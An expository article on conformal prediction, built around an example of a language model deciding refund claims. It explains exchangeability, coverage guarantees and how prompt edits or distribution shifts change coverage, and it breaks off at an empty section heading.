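# Exchangeability and the limits of distribution-free guarantees in deployed AI systems

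## What exchangeability means and what the guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's single answer into a set of candidate answers and limits how often that set leaves out the correct one. The user picks the limit, say 10%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onwards. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, a variant that takes less computation because it needs only one trained model, along with a separate labelled sample. The model can be anything from a linear regression to a language model that a company rents and cannot inspect. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe this flexibility as the method's main appeal, because modern machine-learning algorithms are hard to analyse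 directly and conformal prediction still gives formal guarantees for them at any sample size.

The guarantee depends on one condition, exchangeability, which roughly means that the labelled cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. This condition is harder to meet when an AI system is in daily use, because its operators edit prompts, swap models and rewrite rules while the public changes what it sends in.

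### Exchangeability and independence

Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution, so that (Zσ(1), …, Zσ(n)) has the same distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every permutation σ of the indices. Here each Z is an input paired with its correct answer. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) illustrates the definition with letter tiles. Joe writes each observed value on a tile, puts the tiles in a bag, shakes it and hands it to Bill. The values are exchangeable if Bill, who knows the joint distribution and can see every tile, must still consider every order of the tiles equally likely to be the original.

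Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product of identical factors and the order of multiplication does not matter. Exchangeable draws need not be independent, as Shafer and Vovk show with two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks a coin at random, without saying which, and flips it twice. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09, so the two flips are exchangeable. But they are not independent. Two heads have probability 0.41, so after a first head the chance of a second is 0.41/0.50, or 82%, up from 50% before any flip was seen. In general, averaging two exchangeable distributions preserves exchangeability but usually not independence.

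Every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. This is de Finetti's theorem, which Kuchibhotla (2020) reviews in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*. A finite exchangeable sequence need not be such a mixture. An example is a sequence drawn without replacement from a small pile of heads and tails, where drawing one head makes the next draw less likely to be a head.

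The mixture case matters in practice because it shows which hidden circumstances leave exchangeability intact. Suppose a postal strike affects every refund claim that a shop receives, both those it labels and those it decides afterwards. The strike makes the claims dependent on one another, but they stay exchangeable because it affects them all alike. If the strike ends between the labelling and the deciding, it affects only the labelled claims, and they may no longer be exchangeable with the later ones.

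Cases can each have the same distribution without being exchangeable. Suppose a shop's system always files a duplicate directly after the first claim of the day. Claims one and two then match, and claim three usually differs. Reordering the three would break that pattern, even though each claim on its own looks like any other.

### Setting a threshold at the refund desk

At an imaginary online shop's refund desk, a language model reads each claim and scores two possible decisions, "approve" and "deny". A higher score means the decision fits the claim worse. The shop's policy text determines which decision is correct. If exactly one decision scores at or below a threshold, the desk carries it out automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a person.

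One convenient score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the decision. A claim on which the model puts 97% on "approve" then has a score of 0.03 for "approve" and 0.97 for "deny". Split conformal prediction sets the threshold in four steps:

1. The operator fixes everything that affects the scores: the model, the prompt, the settings, the rules given to the model.
2. The operator collects n claims that played no part in step 1, establishes the correct decision for each, and records the score Sᵢ that the model gives to the correct decision on claim i. These claims are the calibration set. The scores of the wrong decisions do not enter.
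3. The operator chooses an error budget α, the share of misses to allow, sorts the n scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new claim, the desk keeps every decision that scores at or below q̂. The kept decisions form the prediction set.

If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the desk keeps both decisions every time. With α = 0.10, this happens whenever the calibration set has eight claims or fewer.

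With two possible answers, the prediction set can contain only "approve", only "deny", both, or neither. At a threshold of 0.60, the set for a claim with scores of 0.45 and 0.55 contains both decisions. At a threshold of 0.30, the set for a claim with scores of 0.40 and 0.60 is empty. Both claims go to a person, but only the first counts toward coverage, because its set must contain the correct decision and an empty set can't.

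### Why the bound holds

Coverage is the share of cases whose correct answer is in the prediction set. The guarantee is that a new case (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁), exchangeable with the n calibration cases, satisfies

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(Xₙ₊₁) is the prediction set. The proof needs nothing beyond counting ranks.

Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score that the model gives to the correct decision on the new claim. Nobody knows yet which of the claim's two scores this is, but the prediction set contains the correct decision exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. Suppose that no two scores tie. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score, Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂ exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are below Sₙ₊₁, which means that Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.

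Because the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

The probability of a rank of k or lower is therefore k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number, this probability is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds at most 1/(n+1), so coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1), as Kuchibhotla states.

Let n = 99 and α = 0.10. Then k = ⌈100 × 0.90⌉ = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, 90 of which put the correct decision in the set, so coverage is exactly 90%. With one more calibration claim, k = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91 and coverage is 91/101, about 90.1%. The "+1" in the formula counts the new case. Without it, an operator with 100 calibration scores would use the 90th smallest as the threshold, and coverage would be 90/101, about 89.1%.

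Ties are common when a language model outputs its confidence in round numbers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ties leave the lower bound intact and can only raise coverage, by at most the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. When coverage rises this way, the shop sends more claims to people than it needs to. Kuchibhotla breaks the ties by adding a tiny random number to every score, which restores the exact count.

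The rank argument requires exchangeable scores, but the assumption is about cases. Step 1 of the recipe connects the two, because applying one fixed function to exchangeable cases produces exchangeable scores. This reasoning fails if the calibration claims are also used to build the function. A model tends to fit the data it learned from better than new data, so its scores on the reused claims run low, and so does the threshold computed from them. Milder reuse also invalidates the proof. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain why the guarantee lapses when an analyst compares two finished models on the calibration set and keeps the better one. An operator who tries five prompts on the calibration claims and keeps the best makes the same mistake. An operator who edits the prompt after calibration compares scores from one function with a threshold from another, even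 if the claims have not changed.

### What "distribution-free" leaves out

The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so coverage holds even for a bad model, though its sets are larger. Suppose a useless model draws its probability for "approve" at random, evenly between 0 and 1. The scores of the correct decisions are then also spread evenly, and the threshold is close to 0.90. The desk keeps both decisions on about 80% of claims and a single decision on the other 20%, where it is wrong half the time. It therefore misses the correct decision on about 10% of all claims, which matches the guarantee.

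The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution either, which is what statisticians mean by "distribution-free". Older prediction intervals do depend on shape. Shafer and Vovk recall one that R. A. Fisher published in 1935, which contains the next observation 95% of the time whatever the mean and variance, provided that the observations follow a normal distribution. Conformal prediction does not assume that the distribution is normal, smooth or from any other particular family, so refund claims may bunch, skew or trail off in any way.

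Fisher's interval and the conformal interval both assume that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Exchangeability implies that every case has the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. This is a weak assumption for a statistician working with a shuffled dataset, but a strong one for a company whose customers may change over time.

The phrase "distribution-free" can mislead buyers of AI systems. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes using a single reliability number to decide whether to deploy a system. The procedure puts each question to the system several times, ranks the answers by frequency, and has a person check the top answer on 50 to 100 questions. The reliability number is the count of correct top answers divided by n + 1, where n is the number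 of questions checked. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gets 94.6% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Mouzouni writes that the bound needs "no assumptions about the data distribution". This is true of the distribution's shape but too broad if taken literally, because the 94.6% applies only to questions exchangeable with the ones the person checked, and only to the system as it was when it answered them.

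### An average over all claims

Coverage of 90% is an average over the draw of the calibration set, the draw of the new claim, and every kind of claim the desk receives. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. It applies to the procedure before anyone looks at the data, not to each individual prediction set. Shafer and Vovk explain this through betting. Before seeing any data, one could safely offer 19 to 1 that a 95% prediction set will contain the true value. If the set turns out to be empty, the same offer is a sure loss because the set cannot contain the true value.

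The guarantee can hold even when the refund desk gets more than 10% of its automated decisions wrong, and the shop cares most about those decisions because no person reviews them. Suppose the desk handles 1,000 claims with coverage of exactly 90%, so 100 of the prediction sets leave out the correct decision. Suppose also that 500 claims go to a person because their sets contain both possible decisions. Those sets always include the correct one, so all 100 misses fall among the 500 claims with a single decision, and 20% of the automated decisions are wrong.

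More generally, if the desk automates a share p of claims, the bound on coverage limits the error rate among them only to α/p. That limit is 40% at p = 0.25 and 100% at p = 0.10. Empty sets lower the limit, because each one counts as a miss without causing a wrong automated decision. If 6% of claims get an empty set and the remaining 94% a single decision, at most 4 in 94 automated decisions can be wrong, about 4.3%. To know how often automated decisions are wrong, a manager therefore needs the shares of empty, single and double sets as well as the coverage figure.

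The shop can correct some of this unevenness by sorting claims into groups by a rule fixed beforehand, say electronics and clothing, and computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage then reaches 1 − α within every group, under exchangeability alone. This takes more data, since each group needs its own calibration set. It also does not work for automated claims, the group that matters most here. Whether a claim gets a single decision depends on the threshold, so the shop cannot define this group before it calibrates.

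Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee 90% for each individual claim. Suppose some method had this guarantee for every possible distribution. For any claim x and either decision y, there is a possible world almost identical to the real one, except that a tiny fraction of claims are exact copies of x with y as the correct decision. The guarantee covers those copies too, so in that world the method must keep y for claim x at least 90% of the time. But if the fraction is small enough, a calibration set from that world will almost never contain a copy, so the method behaves almost identically in both worlds. It must therefore keep y for claim x at least 90% of the time in the real world as well. Since this holds for either decision, each is missing at most 10% of the time, and the method keeps both at least 80% of the time for every claim, however clear-cut. Angelopoulos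 and colleagues prove the general theorem for inputs that never repeat exactly, and free-text claims come close to that.

### Bounding a loss, or bounding a rate with confidence

Coverage treats every miss alike, but a wrongly denied claim for €400 is worse than one for €4. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, replaces the count of misses with a loss. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i at threshold λ. It must never exceed some maximum B, and it must never rise as λ rises. The method picks the smallest λ for which

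(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the next exchangeable case is then at most α. The extra B charges the unseen case with the worst possible loss in advance.

Coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.10, which allows at most nine misses, so the smallest valid threshold is again the 90th score. To limit the money lost instead, the shop could define the loss for a miss as the claim's value divided by a €500 cap. With α = 0.02 and the same 99 claims, the losses may add up to at most 1, so the threshold must be high enough that the missed calibration claims total no more than €500. The expected loss per new claim is then at most €10.

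The requirement that the loss never rise with λ rules out the desk's most natural choice of loss, which is 1 for a wrong automated decision and 0 otherwise. As the threshold rises, a claim can go from no decision (loss 0) to the wrong one alone (loss 1) to both (loss 0). Angelopoulos and colleagues show in the 2022 paper that for losses of this kind the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the budget. They fix this by assigning each claim, at every threshold, the largest loss it would incur at that threshold or any higher one. At the desk, every claim whose wrong decision has the lower score then has a loss of 1 until the threshold is high enough to admit the correct decision too. This gives a valid bound on wrong automated decisions as a share of all claims, but still not as a share of the automated ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits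 the original proof into two steps. A loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable when one case is added to the data, and that stability is enough to control the risk. Other stable procedures can therefore have guarantees too.

The 2022 experiments agree with the theory. One used 1,000 calibration images of gut polyps and set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Random splitting makes the calibration and test images exchangeable, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the method would work on a hospital's next thousand patients. The standard deviation also shows that the average can be within the limit even when many individual splits exceed it.

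An operator calibrates only once and may want assurance about that one calibration set. A high-probability bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate on future cases is at most α. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain such a bound by running split conformal prediction at a stricter level. For 99 claims, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the operator sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. This threshold is too low only if four or fewer of the 99 scores fall in the worst tenth of the score distribution. About ten are expected there, and the chance of four or fewer is roughly 2.5%. With the 94th score, the chance of setting the threshold too low would be about 6%, which exceeds the 5% limit. The bound also requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than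 exchangeability, because under exchangeability alone the scores in a sample need not settle around their true distribution.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool since 1934, uses the same binomial arithmetic but starts from an observed error count. The operator fixes the threshold, draws m automated decisions at random, has people check them and finds x wrong. The 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate at which the probability of x or fewer errors would be 5%. If 100 checked decisions contain no errors, the bound r solves (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 3%. Unlike marginal coverage, this bound applies directly to the decisions that no person reviews.

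Readers can easily confuse a bound on an expected loss with a bound that holds at a stated confidence, because researchers have long called the latter "risk control" too. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) distinguish their method from that earlier work on this point. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), on generating controllers from written requirements, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), on limiting an automated agent's actions, also use "conformal risk control" only for the bound on expected loss. A buyer who reads that a system's risk is "controlled at 5%" can ask for the value of δ. If there is none, the 5% is an average over the calibration sets the vendor might have drawn, and the risk may be higher with the set it did draw.

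## How far coverage moves when the assumption fails

When exchangeability fails, the proof of coverage no longer applies, but actual coverage may fall, stay the same or rise. Which of these happens depends on where the scores of the correct answers lie relative to a threshold the operator has already fixed.

### Counting the cases that cross the threshold

Let t be the threshold, F₀(t) the share of cases whose correct answer scores at or below t before a change, and F₁(t) the same share afterwards. These shares are the coverage before and after the change, so the loss in coverage is F₀(t) − F₁(t).

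If the same cases arrive before and after, each has two scores: S₀ for its correct answer under the old arrangement and S₁ for its correct answer under the new one. Cases that stay on one side of t cancel out of the difference, which leaves

F₀(t) − F₁(t) = P(S₀ ≤ t < S₁) − P(S₁ ≤ t < S₀).

The loss of coverage is the share of cases pushed above the threshold minus the share pulled below it. Hu and Su (2026) prove this in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* and measure both shares for four language models answering multiple-choice questions, with a threshold set for 90% coverage. One change to the text surrounding the questions pushed 19.8% of cases above the threshold and pulled 3.2% below it, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points. Another change pushed 2.0% above and pulled 6.1% below, so coverage rose by 4.1 points.

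A change in a correct decision's score affects coverage only if the score crosses the threshold, so where the change happens matters more than its size. With a threshold of 0.60, a correct decision whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.55 is still covered, while one whose score rises from 0.59 to 0.61 becomes a miss. If every score rises by a small amount, coverage falls by roughly that amount times the density of scores at the threshold. Coverage is therefore fragile when scores cluster there, as they do when a model reports round numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and 12% of correct decisions score exactly 0.20. If an edit lowers the model's reported confidence in these decisions from 80% to 79%, their scores all rise to 0.21 and coverage drops by 12 points.

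F₀(t) itself varies between calibration sets. With 99 independently drawn claims and the 90th smallest score as the threshold, its standard deviation is about three percentage points. If an operator later finds coverage of 86%, the cause may be a real change or an unlucky calibration set.

### A change that ranking tests miss

Suppose the scores of correct decisions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.9, so coverage is 90%. A new version of the scoring model replaces every score S with √S. Since √S ≤ 0.9 exactly when S ≤ 0.81, coverage falls to 81% and the miss rate rises from 10% to 19%. If the new version squares the scores instead, S² ≤ 0.9 exactly when S ≤ 0.949, and coverage rises to about 95%. Any score without ties can be given an even spread by replacing each value with its percentile among the scores of correct decisions.

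Neither change alters the order of the scores. On every claim, the same decision still has the lower score, so the model prefers the correct decision as often as before. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of ranking quality, also stays the same. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which depends only on order. The threshold depends on the scores' numerical values, which neither measure tests.

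Squaring the model's odds has a similar effect at the refund desk, where the two scores must add up to 1 and so cannot both be replaced by their square roots. Odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, so a score of 0.75 becomes 0.90. (Halving a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how sharply it favours its preferred answer, has this effect.) With the useless model described earlier and its threshold of 0.90, the desk decided 20% of claims automatically and had 90% coverage. After this change, it decides 50% automatically and coverage falls to 75%. The model's preferred decision on each claim stays the same. A manager who tracks only workload would see the share of claims handled by people fall from 80% to 50%, and might consider the update a success.

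### Bounding the loss by a distance

An operator who cannot count the crossings might try to limit the loss by measuring how far the whole score distribution has moved. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d_TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Coverage is the probability that the correct answer scores at or below the threshold t, so it can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions.

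A tighter bound considers only events of this form. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between F₀(x) and F₁(x) at any x, to bound the change in coverage. This distance never exceeds the total variation distance and is sometimes far smaller. Suppose a software update rounds scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 to two decimals. The total variation distance is 1, because the probability that a score is a whole number of hundredths goes from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov distance is 0.005, and coverage at a threshold of 0.9 rises only from 90% to 90.5%.

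Both distances are 0.25 for the square-root change. Based on these distances, coverage could fall as low as 65%, but it actually falls to 81%. Both distances are also 0.25 for the squaring change, even though coverage rises. The distances don't show whether coverage rises or falls, and a bound based on them has to hold for the worst possible threshold.

Collecting more old data does not shrink these corrections. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, call the corrections' practical value in conformal prediction debatable because they vanish only if the old and new distributions approach each other as the calibration set grows, and nothing makes the distributions do so. A shop with 100,000 old claims would know the old 90th percentile very precisely but would still have 81% coverage after the square-root change.

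Estimating the distance is also a problem. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) consider total variation impractical to estimate without knowing the densities. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which for scores is the area between the curves F₀ and F₁ and is easy to compute from samples. They use it to bound the average change in coverage over all error budgets from 0 to 1, rather than the change at the budget in use. Their first bounds need labelled cases from after the change, but an operator who has those can estimate the new coverage directly by counting how many correct answers score at or below t.

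Correia and Louizos also give bounds that need no labels. The correct answer for a new case is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the candidate answers. At the refund desk, this means that coverage lies between the share of claims with both decisions in the set and the share with at least one. Suppose that after a change 50% of claims get both decisions, 45% get one and 5% get none. Coverage is then between 50% and 95%. The 45-point width of this range is the share of claims that the desk decides automatically, so without labels or further assumptions the operator learns nothing about whether those decisions are right. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that these bounds may be loose when nothing is known about the kind of shift, and recommend them mainly as a target for adjusting the weights of calibration cases.

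### A bound for data that drift

The bounds above compare one old distribution with one new one. A calibration set collected over several months may contain many distributions, and its cases may depend on one another. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that holds for any joint distribution at all. Their method gives each calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores, so that recent cases can count for more than old ones. With all weights equal to 1, it is ordinary conformal prediction. The guarantee is

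coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Z is the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The distance d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) measures how easily someone who knew the joint distribution could detect the swap. The factor w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight, and the 1 in the denominator is the new case's weight. Under exchangeability no swap is detectable, so every distance is zero and the coverage guarantee is the usual 1 − α for any choice of weights.

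Angelopoulos and colleagues give a compact version of the proof. Swapping case i with the new case changes the probability of coverage by at most d_TV(Z, Zⁱ). After the swap, coverage requires score i, rather than the new score, to fall within the threshold. For any data, the scores at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. Averaging over all positions by weight therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α minus the weighted average of d_TV(Z, Zⁱ).

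When the cases are independent, each swap affects two positions, so the swap distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. For the square-root change with 99 old claims of equal weight, d is 0.25. Each swap distance is then at most 0.4375, and the weighted sum is at most 0.99 × 0.4375, or about 0.43. The bound therefore guarantees only 47% coverage, while the simple total variation bound guarantees 65% and actual coverage is 81%. We ​ights cannot help here because every calibration claim is equally out of date.

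The weights help when the data change gradually or when the operator has labelled some cases since a break. Suppose the distance from the new case grows by at most ε with each step back in time, and the weights shrink by a factor ρ with each step. Barber and colleagues show that coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is two percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. After an abrupt change followed by k labelled cases, it falls by at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, that limit is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300. A smaller ρ reduces the influence of old cases sooner, but it leaves fewer cases to determine the threshold, and the prediction sets tend to grow.

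The swap distances can also be small when the sequence as a whole is plainly not exchangeable. Suppose "approve" is correct for 51% of even-numbered claims and 49% of odd-numbered ones. The alternation is easy to detect in a long enough log, but a swap of any two claims is almost undetectable, so the bound limits the loss of coverage to four percentage points.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity records from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999, predicting the transfer of power between them with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values, and coverage was low for a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. It covered 89.9% when the same records were put in random order, so the loss came from the order of the data. Weights with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage on the original sequence to 89.0%, with intervals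 about 7% wider. A second experiment used 2020 US presidential election results from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the results in 1,957 counties elsewhere. Ordinary conformal prediction covered only 74.3% of those results.

These experiments measured coverage by checking the true answers afterwards. To calculate the bound itself, an operator would need the distances, which they cannot compute. The raw cases include everything a customer submits, so if the shop adds a new greeting to its claim form, old claims can be distinguished from new ones. The distance is then 1 and the bound guarantees no coverage, even if the model ignores the greeting. Barber and colleagues prove a version that uses scores instead of raw cases and is never looser and often much tighter. It still requires the joint distribution of all n + 1 scores, but the operator has seen only one sequence, which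 lacks the new case's correct answer.

The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is meaningless when the bound is very large, and that the weights have to come from prior knowledge, such as a belief that recent cases resemble the next one. It also proves a matching limit on how far coverage can rise, and notes that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low. Any loss of coverage is added to α, not multiplied by it, so an operator who sets α = 1% and loses five percentage points of coverage goes from one miss in a hundred to six.

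### When coverage falls to zero

No general bound can rule out complete failure. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, give a simple example in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1. If there are enough calibration cases for the threshold to be finite, it is 0, and no prediction set contains the correct answer. The two score distributions do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1. Doula and Mühlhäuser add that a mismatch can also raise coverage or barely affect it.

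When coverage falls to zero, the refund desk may make no automated decisions, or it may get every one of them wrong. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and an edited prompt makes the model report its scores as percentages, 3 and 97 instead of 0.03 and 0.97. Both numbers exceed 0.60, so every prediction set is empty and every claim goes to a person. The queue is long, but no automated decision is wrong. Suppose instead that the shop sells only headphones, receives claims only for opened pairs, and stops refunding these. The model has not been updated, so it still scores "approve" at 0.03 and "deny" at 0.97. Every set contains "approve" alone, and every automated decision is wrong. A policy reversal causes these errors only where the set contains a single decision.

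### What moves, and which repair can work

Correia and Louizos observe that every kind of shift affects the guarantee through the distribution of scores. A fall in F₁(t) therefore does not show which kind of shift caused it, and it can happen even if no individual score changes. Suppose electronics make up a fifth of claims and clothing the rest, and coverage is 70% for electronics and 95% for clothing. Overall coverage is then 90%. If electronics grow to half of all claims and the model scores each claim as before, overall coverage falls to 82.5%.

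A repair has to replace the outdated parts of the calibration set, and which parts are outdated depends on what changed.

| Change at the refund desk | Claims that arrive | Correct decision for the same claim | Score for the same claim and decision | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions or a new scoring model | Same | Same | Changes | Scoring change |
| New policy text | Same | Changes for some claims | Often changes, because the model may read the policy text | Conditional shift, often with a scoring change |
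| New traffic mix | Change | Same | Same | Covariate shift |
| New kind of fraud | Change | Can change | Same | Covariate and conditional shift together |

If only the scoring changes, the shop can keep the old claims and their labels, rescore the claims with the new prompt or model, and compute a new threshold. If the policy text changes, someone must first relabel each old claim it affects under the new policy, because the old label would put the wrong decision's score into the calculation.

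When the traffic mix changes, the labels and scores in the calibration data are still right, but the proportions of the different kinds of claim are wrong. The shop can correct for this by weighting each old claim by how much more or less common its kind has become, a method known as weighting by density ratio. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the ratio depends only on the inputs, so the shop can estimate it from unlabelled new claims. The method requires that every kind of claim now arriving could also have appeared in the calibration data, so it doesn't work for claims about a product the shop did not sell when that data was collected.

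The same weighting does nothing after a scoring change. As Hu and Su point out, if the inputs are equally common before and after, every ratio is 1 and the threshold stays where it was. Weighting cannot correct for an edited prompt even if the prompt counts as part of the model's input, which would make the edit a covariate shift. No calibration case contains the new prompt, so the required ratio does not exist.

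New fraud is the hardest of the four. Fraudsters may send kinds of claims the shop has never seen, and they may also copy the wording of honest claims, so that a text that used to deserve "approve" now often deserves "deny". Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting restores coverage after any shift, provided that each new combination of input and correct answer was possible before and the operator knows how much more common each combination has become. The shop needs labels on claims received since the fraud began to work out these changes in frequency, which depend on how the correct decisions relate to the new claims.

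Real changes often belong to more than one class. A shop may revise its returns policy before the holidays and paste the new text into the prompt, just as gift purchases change what customers send back. Its old claims then need new labels because the policy changed, new scores because the prompt changed, and new weights because the mix of returns changed. A threshold that corrects for only one of these has no coverage guarantee.

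## Changed instructions, context and inference settings

An operator can reword a prompt, add material to the model's context, or alter its inference settings without changing the cases or their correct answers. These changes affect how the model scores cases. They are quick to make, and the person who makes one may not know that a threshold depends on the old scores.

### How an edited prompt moves a score

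A language model reads the instructions and the claim as a single text and computes a number, the logit, for each possible continuation. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. With two decisions, the odds of "approve" against "deny" are exp(ℓ_approve − ℓ_deny), and the desk's score for "approve" is one minus the probability of "approve". New wording in the instructions can change both logits, and therefore the score, on every claim, while the threshold remains the one the operator set for scores under the old wording.

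Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the shop adds the sentence "Approve only if the evidence is clear", which halves the odds of "approve" on every claim. The probability of "approve" drops only from 97% to 94% for a clear-cut claim, but from 55% to 38% for a doubtful one. The doubtful claim's scores used to be 0.45 for "approve" and 0.55 for "deny", so the desk kept both decisions and a person handled the claim. The scores are now 0.62 and 0.38, so the desk denies the claim automatically. If "approve" is correct, the edit has caused a wrong automated decision.

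The same edit fixes errors on other claims. When "deny" was correct but had a probability of only 35%, the desk approved the claim automatically. The edit raises that probability to 52%, so both decisions pass and the claim goes to a person. Whether coverage falls or rises depends on which kind of crossing is more common, as the previous section showed.

If an edit halved the odds on every claim, an operator could calculate its effect on paper. A real edit may instead raise the probability of "approve" for damaged parcels and lower it for late returns. The operator then cannot derive the new scores from the old ones and has to run the edited prompt on the calibration claims to get them.

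### Three ways of asking the same questions

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured how a threshold calibrated with one prompt performs with another. They split ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 four-choice science questions, into halves of 586 for calibration and testing. Their main example is Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They calibrated it with a default template containing a few solved examples, then tried a template in formal academic language and another that asks for explicit reasoning steps.

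Salem and colleagues' system either gives the model's preferred answer or abstains, rather than building prediction sets. It answers when the negative logarithm of that answer's probability is at or below a threshold. They set the threshold to the largest of 100 candidate values at which the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate is no more than 10%. In their results, "risk" means the error rate among answered questions, not one minus coverage. It corresponds to the share of the refund desk's automated decisions that are wrong.

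| Model | Template | Error rate, old threshold | Error rate, recalibrated | Share answered, old threshold | Share answered, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Default | 7.3% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Formal | 7.8% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 20.3% | 6.7% | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Default | 7.7% | 7.7% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formal | 9.9% | 7.4% | 81.2% | 76.0% |
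| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 4.3% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Default | 7.3% | 7.3% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Formal | 6.2% | 7.3% | 50.4% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Reasoning | 4.8% | 7.1% | 35.4% | 46.0% |

For Qwen3-4B, the formal template made almost no difference, but the reasoning template raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. Recomputing the threshold from answers under the reasoning template lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

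Salem and colleagues explain the jump to 20.3% by saying that the reasoning template spreads Qwen's probability more thinly over the answers, but that can explain only part of it. Thinner spreading raises the scores, so fewer answers should pass the old threshold, and the share of questions answered did fall from 87% to 67%. Even so, wrong answers rose from about 6% of all questions to about 14%. Under the new template, a low score must have become a less reliable sign that an answer was right. The recalibrated figures support this, since at a similar error rate the model could answer less than half as many questions as it could with the default prompt.

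The reasoning template had the opposite effect on the two other models. Error rates under the old threshold fell to 4.3% and 4.8%, and recalibration let both models answer about 11 percentage points more of the questions. With the template, the old threshold was unsafe for Qwen but needlessly strict for Llama, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a third model.

The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Llama answered about 476 test questions with the formal template, so its 9.9% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be above or below the 10% limit. Gemma answered 52% of questions with the default template here but 29% in the paper's main experiment, which is another reason to discount differences of a few points. Chance does not explain Qwen's 20.3%, which is five standard errors above the limit.

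### Context that was absent at calibration

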